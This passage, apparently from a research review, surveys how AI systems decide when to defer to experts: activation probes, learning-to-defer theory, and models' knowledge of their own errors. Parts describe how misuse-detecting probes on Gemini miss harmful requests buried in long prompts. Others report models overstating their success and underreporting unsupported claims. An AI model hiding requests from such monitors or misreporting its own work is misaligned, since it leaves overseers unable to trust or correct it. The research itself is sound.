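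The probe was much better at catching some errors than others. Its AUROC was 0.81 for specific but false answers, which made up 70% of the failures, but 0.47, no better than chance, for slips in multi-step reasoning, perhaps because a slip halfway through an answer leaves no trace before the answer begins. When He and colleagues waited for two more pieces of the answer, the average AUROC on the outside questions rose from 0.76 to 0.79, but the handoff came later.

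### Flagging high-stakes conversations

The right threshold for deferring also depends on how bad a mistake would be, which varies between conversations. A probe that detects high stakes could help set the threshold even if it provides no information about whether the answer is right.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training conversations. On real conversations, including medical notes and requests for help with mental health, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. They performed about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run improved them further.

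The probe isn't reliable enough to work alone, despite its high AUROC. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and 99 low-stakes ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a filter. In their tests, a larger model checked the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the middle of the range, and they suggest a person could do the same. Sending 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as having that model check all of them.

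Single words caused some of the errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the probe may also have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. However, the researchers found that people mostly agreed with its labels.

### What happened on long inputs to Gemini

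Google DeepMind faced a different problem in developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that works on short prompts can fail when the same request appears inside a large codebase. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

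A probe that averages its token scores over a long prompt can miss a short harmful request. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request score 8 each, while 990 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.91, which looks harmless. If the probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, the score is 8.

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that works roughly this way and also learns to weight some tokens more than others. It missed 3% of the long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Taking a maximum can easily cause too many false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. One version that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

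The final design applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system passes prompts below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers chose the probe's own threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Their findings helped Google put such probes into its public Gemini products.

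### Bayesian self-escalation

The probes described so far produce one score, either before or after the answer. Shaikh instead proposes a running estimate that changes with every token, so that a small model can hand over a task as soon as success looks unlikely. The method's name, Bayesian self-escalation, is misleading because a rule fitted on past runs makes the decision, and the model never outputs a judgment about whether to continue.

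In the idealised version, each new piece of evidence changes the odds of success. If the small model solves 60% of tasks, the odds start at 3 to 2. Suppose a token is very uncertain, and tokens like it are twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The odds then halve to 3 to 4, a 43% chance of success. A second such token would lower the chance to 27%.

The simplest threshold compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. It adds the cost of the remaining steps to the earlier threshold for a fallible expert. If each further step costs κ and T − t steps are left, the small model should hand over when its estimated chance of success is below

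q − c_l/c_w + (T − t) × κ/c_w

With q = 0.90, c_l = 0.15, c_w = 1 and κ = 0.002, the threshold at the end of a 40-step task is 0.90 − 0.15 = 75%. At the first step, the 39 remaining steps raise it by 7.8 points to 82.8%. The average task starts at a 60% chance, below this threshold, and the rule handed over 62% of simulated tasks at the first token. The rule doesn't account for the option of waiting for more evidence and handing over later. The best schedule, which has much lower early thresholds, handed over 40% of tasks instead of 68% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

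The extra cost from errors in the estimated chance of success is at most c_w times the average error. An error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimated and true chances. In the loan example, a true chance of 70% and an estimate of 80% lie on either side of the 75% threshold, so the system wrongly acts and loses $10. That loss is $200 times the 5-point gap between the true chance and the threshold, while the bound is $200 times the full 10-point error, or $20. The loss can't exceed the bound, because when an error changes the decision, the true chance is never farther from the threshold than from the estimate.

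Shaikh also restates the bound in terms of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the estimate's Brier score is 0.01 worse than the best possible from the same evidence, the extra cost is at most c_w × √0.01, or $20 here. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between tasks. Good calibration alone isn't enough, because an estimate that is always 60% is perfectly calibrated if the model succeeds on 60% of tasks, but it doesn't distinguish the tasks where the model will succeed from those where it will fail.

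The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 62.3% of them alone, and the 7B version solved 80.9%. A logistic regression estimated the small model's chance of success from running averages of its token probabilities and two related measures of uncertainty. These all come from the model's outputs, so this version is closer to a post-hoc rule than to a probe of internal activations, but a probe's score could be used as the evidence instead.

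Shaikh had registered three predictions in advance, and the test confirmed two of them:

- **Handing over early should beat waiting for the small model to finish.** The early rule needed 30% fewer tokens to reach 75% accuracy. The count treats tokens from both models as equally expensive, so the real saving in computation is probably smaller.
- **The estimate should improve as the model writes.** Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end.
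- **The advantage should shrink as calibration gets worse.** The experiment did not test this.

The experiment also used one constant threshold, so it didn't test the schedule that did best in the simulation. Both models failed on 43 of the tasks, so no rule for choosing between them could have achieved a success rate above 83.3%.

### When the cases change

Probes can lose much of their accuracy on questions that differ from their training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Their score measures how much answer quality improves when a system withholds the answers it is least sure of, from 0 for a random ordering of answers by confidence to 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, it includes a method that needs no training, which uses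 the probability the model gave its own answer.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
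| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe is better than the answer probability only on familiar data. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The answer probability was no better than chance on those answers, so an operator can't simply switch to it.

When the data changes, the activations still contain information about whether an answer is right. Stacey and colleagues trained a new probe on the new data, and it worked well again. The old probe's weights no longer fit because the pattern of activations that goes with a right answer has changed.

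A similar problem arises with code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models judge whether programs were correct, then tried to predict when those judgments were right. No method worked reliably when moved from one set of programming problems to another. Predicting whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but mainly because the methods detected problems that the model tends to fail. This may be enough to decide which problems to hand over, but it helps little in choosing among several attempts at the same problem.

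The choice of layer can matter as much as the training data. When He and colleagues typed maths questions into their speech model, a probe on layer 22 had an AUROC of 0.93, while one on the final layer had 0.37, worse than guessing. With spoken questions, the final-layer probe reached 0.94. The language model that the speech model was built from showed no such decline on typed questions, so later training must have caused it. A developer's update could therefore ruin a well-placed probe without making the model's answers worse.

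### Labels, access and refitting

The number of labels a probe needs varies widely. HARISSA used more than 10,000 graded questions for MedQA, and each option had to answer all of them. Using another model as the grader is cheaper, but the probe then also learns that model's mistakes.

Access is a harder limit, because an operator can record activations only if it runs the model itself or the developer provides them. A company that uses a closed model over the internet therefore usually has to rely on the developer's own probes. Shaikh notes that many such services don't even provide token probabilities while the model is writing.

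A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, because the same position in another model's activations represents something different. When He and colleagues turned to a second speech model, the same procedure worked, but they had to fit a new probe. Even scores from models of the same family may not be comparable. When Alkiek and colleagues ran all four model sizes on every question and chose the highest-scoring answer, accuracy on MedQA was only 1.3 points higher than with the largest model alone, and the system took about twice as long.

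## What the theoretical guarantees cover in practice

One argument for separately trained deferral rules is that they come with proofs, while a language model that decides for itself when to escalate has none. However, Mozannar and Sontag's consistency proof assumes that training can choose among all conceivable functions and has unlimited data. Researchers have since proved results for more realistic conditions, and "consistency" now covers three properties. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes how researchers adapted these properties from ordinary classification by replacing the classification error with the deferral loss.

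### Three kinds of consistency

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent. This means that as training brings the surrogate loss down to its minimum, the system's error also falls to its minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to score every possible X-ray independently of the others and has unlimited X-rays to train on, each with the radiologist's reading and the true diagnosis. The proof gives no guarantee for a hospital that fits a linear model to 1,000 readings.

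The other two properties refer to a hypothesis set, H, the set of rules that training can choose from. Realizable H-consistency applies when some rule in H makes no errors. Suppose the radiologist reads every older patient's X-ray correctly, and a straight line separates the healthy younger patients from the ill ones. A rule that defers on everyone above a certain age and uses the line for the rest is then perfect, and minimising the loss over H finds a perfect rule. If the radiologist misreads the X-ray of one older patient in a thousand, H may contain no perfect rule, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

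An H-consistency bound also holds for imperfect rules. It limits how far the system's error can exceed the best in H, given how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. For one loss, the limit is √(2t), where t is the excess surrogate loss. If training stops 0.005 above the minimum, the system makes at most 10 more errors per 100 cases than the best rule in H. To guarantee at most one more, training would have to get within 0.00005 of the minimum.

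This leaves out a correction called the minimizability gap. It is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single rule in H can achieve and the lowest average loss possible if each input could have its own rule from H. The gap is zero when H contains every function, so an H-consistency bound always implies Bayes-consistency. When H is limited, the surrogate's gap is added to t and can make the bound much looser.

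In ordinary classification, a bound also implies realizable H-consistency, because the gap disappears when a perfect rule exists. This implication fails in learning to defer. When the expert is right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is −log s_y − log s_defer, where s_y is the output for the correct label. The two outputs sum to at most 1, so the loss is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, even for a perfect rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should Predict?* that this loss penalises the classifier for getting a case wrong even when the system defers it. A limited classifier may then miss the perfect rule, as in the earlier two-group example.

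Realizable H-consistency doesn't imply Bayes-consistency either. The 2018 loss by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel is realizable H-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, so it can't have an H-consistency bound. In Mozannar and Sontag's tests, this loss led to almost no deferral.

### Losses with all three properties

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that removes the unwanted penalty. Apart from a constant factor, it is −log s_y when the expert is wrong and −log(s_y + s_defer) when the expert is right. When the expert is right, the network can reduce the loss to zero by either answering correctly or deferring. They proved that the loss is realizable H-consistent but could not settle whether it is Bayes-consistent.

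Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it is, and placed it in a family of losses with all three properties. Their proof for the logarithmic version assumes that the input fully determines the expert's answer. That assumption doesn't hold for a radiologist who also examines the patients and so may read identical X-rays differently.

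In an invented example, label 1 has a 60% chance of being correct and label 2 has a 40% chance. The expert is right 70% of the time whichever label is correct, so the system should defer. But the outputs that minimise the logarithmic loss are 0.391 for label 1, 0.222 for label 2 and 0.387 for deferring, so the system answers with label 1.

Another loss in the family replaces −log(u) with 1 − u. Its average in this case is 1 − (0.6 × s_1 + 0.4 × s_2 + 0.7 × s_defer), which is lowest when the network puts all its probability on deferring. Mao and colleagues prove that this loss has all three properties for any cost of deferring. However, its bound multiplies the excess surrogate loss by the number of labels plus one, so with 1,000 labels and an excess of 0.001, the bound allows any error rate. The network also learns slowly from bad mistakes. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1%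 and the expert is wrong, the push towards that label is a hundred times weaker than with the logarithmic loss.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to several experts, where only the 1 − u version has all three properties. They also showed that deferral rules for an already trained predictor can have all three properties with one expert, and with more experts under further assumptions. The guarantees therefore give no reason to prefer joint training over a post-hoc rule.

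So far, the theoretical guarantees have made little difference to accuracy. In the 2024 paper's tests on three real datasets, the best loss with all three properties beat Mozannar and Sontag's by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Another loss without realizable H-consistency came within 0.2 points of the best on every dataset. With only three runs per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

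### Why training may not find the best rule

Consistency describes the minimum of the loss, but training may not reach that minimum. Mozannar and colleagues studied this problem for half-spaces, the regions on one side of a straight line or of its equivalent in more dimensions. Without deferral, a standard method quickly finds a half-space that classifies every case correctly, if one exists. They proved that with deferral, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 50% by any fixed margin, even when a perfect classifier and rejector exist. Random guessing between two labels already has an expected error rate of 50%. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, which roughly means that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

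The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only for points inside both of two half-spaces. A perfect system uses the first half-space as its classifier and defers every point outside the second, where "no" is correct. An algorithm that could always find such a classifier and deferral rule could also learn an intersection of two half-spaces, which earlier work had shown to be intractable.

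This is a worst case, and many real problems are easier. In a simulation with 30 input features where a perfect pair existed, the 2023 loss and an exact solver got close to zero error, while all the earlier methods failed. With noisier data and 1,000 examples, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact solver reached 11.2%, the 2023 loss 17.8% and Mozannar and Sontag's loss 21.4%. The exact solver becomes too slow on large datasets.

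Results for half-spaces can be relevant to neural networks because engineers often freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top. For larger networks, Montreuil and colleagues show that with PiCCE, which credits only one correct expert per example, a slightly higher starting score can decide which of two equally good experts the system learns to use. Training then keeps widening the gap between their scores.

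### When the expert gets tired

Most of these theorems assume that the expert is equally reliable at all times. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

Suppose a model is right on 75% of some type of case, and the expert's accuracy falls from 83% to 72% over the morning. A rule trained on the whole morning always defers, because the expert's average accuracy is about 77%. Late in the morning, when the expert's accuracy has fallen to 72%, deferring causes three more errors per 100 cases than using the model's answers. The best rule compares the model's accuracy with the expert's current accuracy, so it stops deferring when the expert falls below 75%.

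Mou and colleagues' system tracks the expert's recent results with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. They tested it on images with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as that of three real annotators had. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignores time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue, since withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

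Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check.

### When the pool of experts changes

The available experts can also change from case to case. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study this setting for a system that learns while in use and receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Their guarantee limits regret, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T cases, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), or √T under a further condition, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

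The bound on errors grows with the combined number of labels and experts, raised to the power 1.5. With ten of each and the other quantities set to 1, it is about 90 × T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases the system has handled. This is larger than T until about 729,000 cases, so before then the bound doesn't rule out an error on every case. Unstated constants could raise or lower this figure. The theorem also assumes linear scores, a minimizability gap of zero and a fixed relationship between inputs and correct labels.

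The algorithm must also explore by sometimes picking at random from all the labels and available experts. In a hospital, that would mean giving some patients a random diagnosis.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) considers experts whose errors are predictable, such as a weather model that always forecasts too high. The system can learn to correct these errors but does so poorly at first, so it may stop buying forecasts that would have become useful. The paper's method accounts for this, and its regret grows only slightly faster than √T. The guarantee assumes that asking an expert doesn't change the outcome. This is true of the weather, but a doctor's second opinion can change the treatment and therefore the outcome.

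### When one step affects the next

In most of these theorems, a deferral decision affects only the case at hand. But an agent's choices also affect its later steps, so even perfectly accurate confidence estimates for each step don't give the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with a two-step task in which each step has a 50% chance of success. If the same coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only when the first one fails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25% in both cases.

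A threshold on each step's confidence doesn't determine how often an agent fails at a whole task, and in a long task the failure rate can vary widely. If each of 20 steps is 95% likely to succeed and their errors are unrelated, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. If the only possible error is one misunderstanding that ruins every step, the task succeeds 95% of the time.

The risk of failure alone isn't enough to decide when to ask, either. An agent may be equally likely to open the wrong file or send an email to the wrong person, but it can close the file and can't recall the email. The survey therefore proposes comparing the expected result of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. This comparison requires an estimate of how well the agent could recover later, which an ordinary rejector never learns. Mou and colleagues mention a method by Joshi and colleagues that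 plans deferrals over a sequence of decisions using a learned model of how the task unfolds, but the accuracy of that model limits how good the plans can be.

### How many expert answers the theory needs

Because expert answers are expensive to collect, Charusaie and colleagues designed active-learning methods that choose which cases to show the expert.

The general guarantees for finite data can be very weak. Mozannar and colleagues give a bound on how much the exact solver's error can rise between training and use. With 30 input features, limits of 1 on the size of the weights and 95% confidence, this bound falls below 100 percentage points only when the data contain about 31,000 cases that the expert got wrong, or about 310,000 cases in total if the expert errs on 10% of them. In the noisy simulation, the solver came within 4 points of the best possible error rate with only 1,000 examples.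 Testing a rule on held-out cases is therefore a much better guide to its performance than the bound.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Self-judged deferral can have a similar guarantee about training. Reasoning models are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence r with its answer, and subtracts from this reward the Brier score, which is the squared difference between r and the outcome. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r².

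Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − p) × r² = p² − (r − p)²

The second term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the model scores best on average when it reports its true chance of being right. At p = 70%, a model that reports 70% scores 0.49 on average, while one that reports 100% scores 0.40. When r = p, the average score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

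Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities in this way are called proper, but not every proper rule also encourages correct answers. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score, but not with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. Under the combined logarithmic rule, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn 0.

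Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 37 percentage points with the usual reward and 3 with the new one, while accuracy was nearly the same. On six other question sets, the gap was 46 points with the usual reward and 21 with the new one. The model was still overconfident on these sets, and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the new reward and also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning.

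The theorem describes the model that would earn the highest possible reward on the training questions. Training may not produce that model, and users may ask different kinds of questions. The reward also depends on the grader, so a model trained with a faulty grader learns to predict that grader's verdicts. Mozannar and Sontag's theorem has the same limits because it describes only the best result of training.

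A separately trained confidence estimator has the same limits. Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, using another proper scoring rule, to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. The gap between its confidence and the first model's accuracy was 7 points on the training task and 24 on the others. The proofs therefore do little to distinguish a separate rule from a model trained to judge itself.

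### What an operator can check

An operator who buys a deferral system can't confirm most of these guarantees by observing it:

| Guarantee | What checking it requires | Can the operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the training loss | Knowing the loss and the hypothesis set, and whether training came close to the minimum | No |
| Limit on regret | Results for options the system did not choose | Not from its ordinary log |
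| Honest confidence as the best policy in training | Knowing the reward and how close the model came to the best policy | No, but it can compare stated confidence with results |
| Conformal success rate | Recent cases with known answers, similar to future ones | Yes, by counting successes |
| Error rate on cases the model handles alone | Correct answers for a random sample of those cases | Yes, for any design |

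The last check doesn't require a theory of how the system makes its decisions. Suppose a lender has reviewers check 300 randomly chosen loans that the model decided alone, and they find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time, so the lender can be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. At $50 per review, the check costs $15,000, and the lender has to repeat it when the model or the mix of applications changes. For an agent, the sample should consist of whole tasks, because errors at different steps of a task are related.

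If the error rate is too high, a lender with an external threshold can use the audited cases to estimate how many errors a higher setting would have caught. If the model outputs only its decision to escalate, the lender has to rerun the model after any change to see the effect.

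## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider does

Letting the acting model decide when to defer is most useful if it has information about its errors that no outside predictor can recover. If another model can predict those errors equally well, an operator can get the same signal from a separate rule and keep the deferral threshold outside the acting model.

The claim that models have such information goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly before it wrote anything. On trivia questions, the estimate had an AUROC of 0.86. It also rose when the researchers added relevant information to the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it went from 18% to 78% when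 they included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the model might only be judging how hard a question is for anyone. They took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Each model's average estimate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted its own results slightly better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two were equally good at predicting A's. Even this early evidence suggested that the estimates depended mostly on the question and only a little on the particular model.

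### Predicting another model's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this kind of test on larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them would answer exam questions correctly. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%. These two figures reveal little, because Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly, and a predictor that said "right" every time would do as well. The AUROC is more informative:

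| What the predictor saw | Whose errors | Llama as predictor | Qwen as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Llama's | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Question only | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Question and answer | Llama's | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Question and answer | Qwen's | 0.784 | 0.838 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every row, including those about Llama. Its lead was largest when it was given Llama's answers, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly. In another test, Qwen3-8B, without any training, was the best predictor for all five small models, including the four other than itself. A well-informed outsider can therefore spot the acting model's errors better than the acting model can.

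A predictor separate from the acting model can learn from the records of many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on past answers from eight models, each marked right or wrong and labelled with the name of the model that gave it. They call the result a generalized correctness model. The table compares it with other ways of predicting Llama3-70B's errors from the question and answer. In the table, self-reported confidence is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

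| Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's self-reported confidence | 0.584 | 20.0 points |
| Llama, trained on its own record | 0.788 | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Llama's record | 0.803 | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.849 | 2.5 points |

When errors were limited to 5% of the answers given, the eight-model predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's self-reported confidence. But most of the improvement in AUROC came from training on past results, which also helped Llama. The comparison is strong evidence for keeping records of a model's errors and weaker evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

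Self-reports were also much better for some models. For Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, untrained confidence had an AUROC of 0.861, close to the eight-model predictor's 0.877. That predictor was trained without Qwen3-32B's record, so its training carried over to new models, though it carried over less well to new questions. On trivia, the predictor still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 10.5 points until the researchers recalibrated it on 5% of the new data.

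### Questions on which the models disagree

These comparisons may hide private information, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. A predictor with perfect information about the second model's errors, and none about the first's, would be right about the first model on that 80% and wrong on the other 20%. Accuracy averaged over all questions therefore can't show whether a predictor has information about the first model's errors or only about the second's.

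Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the full test sets, probes using another model's activations did as well as those using the model's own in mathematics, and on factual questions for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own activations gave better predictions of its factual errors. But they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma's advantage may have come from better representations in general.

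The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on the questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model is right on them exactly when the other is wrong, so an outside probe could have learned to reverse its signal.

On factual questions, the self-probes now did better for every model and dataset in the main test, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. The advantage first appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. On mathematics questions, the self-probes had no advantage at any depth. This is plausibly because a model's ability to recall a fact depends on what it memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly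 on the problem.

The disagreement test is better for deferral as well as for theory. If a small model can pass questions to another model, deferring changes whether the system answers correctly only when one model is right and the other is wrong.

The private signal is small, though. In a version of the test that added a larger outside model, Gemma's self-probe beat the best outside probe by 0.034 AUROC on one set of trivia questions, closing 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.50 for the outside probe and about 0.53 for the self-probe, so even the self-probe is barely useful for choosing between two models. The test may also exaggerate the advantage. Any information the outside model's activations carry about its own success is misleading on these questions, so an outside probe can score worse than one that had learned only about the question.

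The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B showed the same advantage on two of the three factual datasets, but this doesn't establish how much private information a frontier model has. The probes also read only the question, so they would miss anything that emerges while the model is answering, such as two competing dates for the same event. Alkiek and colleagues found that a probe on the finished answer was much more accurate on medical questions than one on the prompt, but they didn't test whether an outsider could have matched it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives some reason to think an outsider could. A smaller outside model reading a finished text located the start of false passages at least as well as the writing model's own activations did, but only with one family of detectors, and simpler detectors slightly favoured the writing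 model.

### From activations to stated confidence

Private information in a model's activations helps self-judged deferral only if it affects the model's decisions or output. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether they could. If the models' answers reflected their individual strengths, a model that answered "yes" should tend to outperform one that answered "no" to the same question. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between models' differences in confidence and their differences in performance was only 0.04, and it disappeared among models of similar ability. The models largely agreed about which questions looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes".

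In a second test, Moran and Whiting asked one typical model the same question about its abilities 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. The average opinion of all the models predicted its success better than its own confidence did in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group average and 0.62 for the model's own answers.

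Mathematics seemed to be an exception until Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. An operator might not mind, since a failed attempt is a good reason to defer, but the attempt can take as much computation as answering.

These results fit with those from *Masked by Consensus* if the activations contain a weak private signal that mostly fails to affect the model's "yes" or "no". A probe could then recover that signal. However, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that a probe may instead detect whether the model judges its answer to be right. Lu collected right answers that a model had confidently rejected and wrong answers that it had confidently endorsed, from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. For all four, a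 probe fitted only to correctness on maths questions and then applied to film questions, or the reverse, ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often they occur. But a probe can fail when the model's judgement of its answer is confidently wrong, which is when an operator most needs a second opinion.

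### Comparing a model with itself and with others

Self-assessment can still be useful for sorting one model's outputs. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked them to write something personal, such as a description of the user's apartment. Each model then labelled the claims in its own text that the facts did not support, and a separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, also labelled the claims. In a sample of 400, the judge agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about whether a claim went beyond the facts.

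For each model, the researchers checked how well its own audit picked out the responses with more unsupported claims than usual. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 and was above 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of task, since 58% of the claims about apartments were unsupported, compared with 27% of those about birthday gifts.

Comparing the audits of different models gave the opposite impression. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. But the individual differences are large:

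| Model | Claims it labelled unsupported | Claims the judge labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

An operator who chose the model with the best self-report would have picked Qwen3-8B, which the judge rated worst of all 12. This mismatch probably arises because some models apply a stricter standard than others. For the same reason, a threshold that works for one model's self-assessments may let through far more errors from another, so operators should reset the threshold against known results whenever they change models. The study concerns claims about people, so these gaps may differ in size for factual questions or actions.

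### What an agent may know about its own run

Stated confidence tends to be more useful for answering questions than for writing software. In Del and colleagues' tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 on law questions to 0.79 on engineering questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested other models as coding agents on 100 difficult changes to real software projects and got generally lower figures:

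| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, although the differences are within the margin of error. Watching the work in progress did not reliably help either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell on successful and failed tasks alike. Newer models may make better estimates, just as they are better at asking for missing information.

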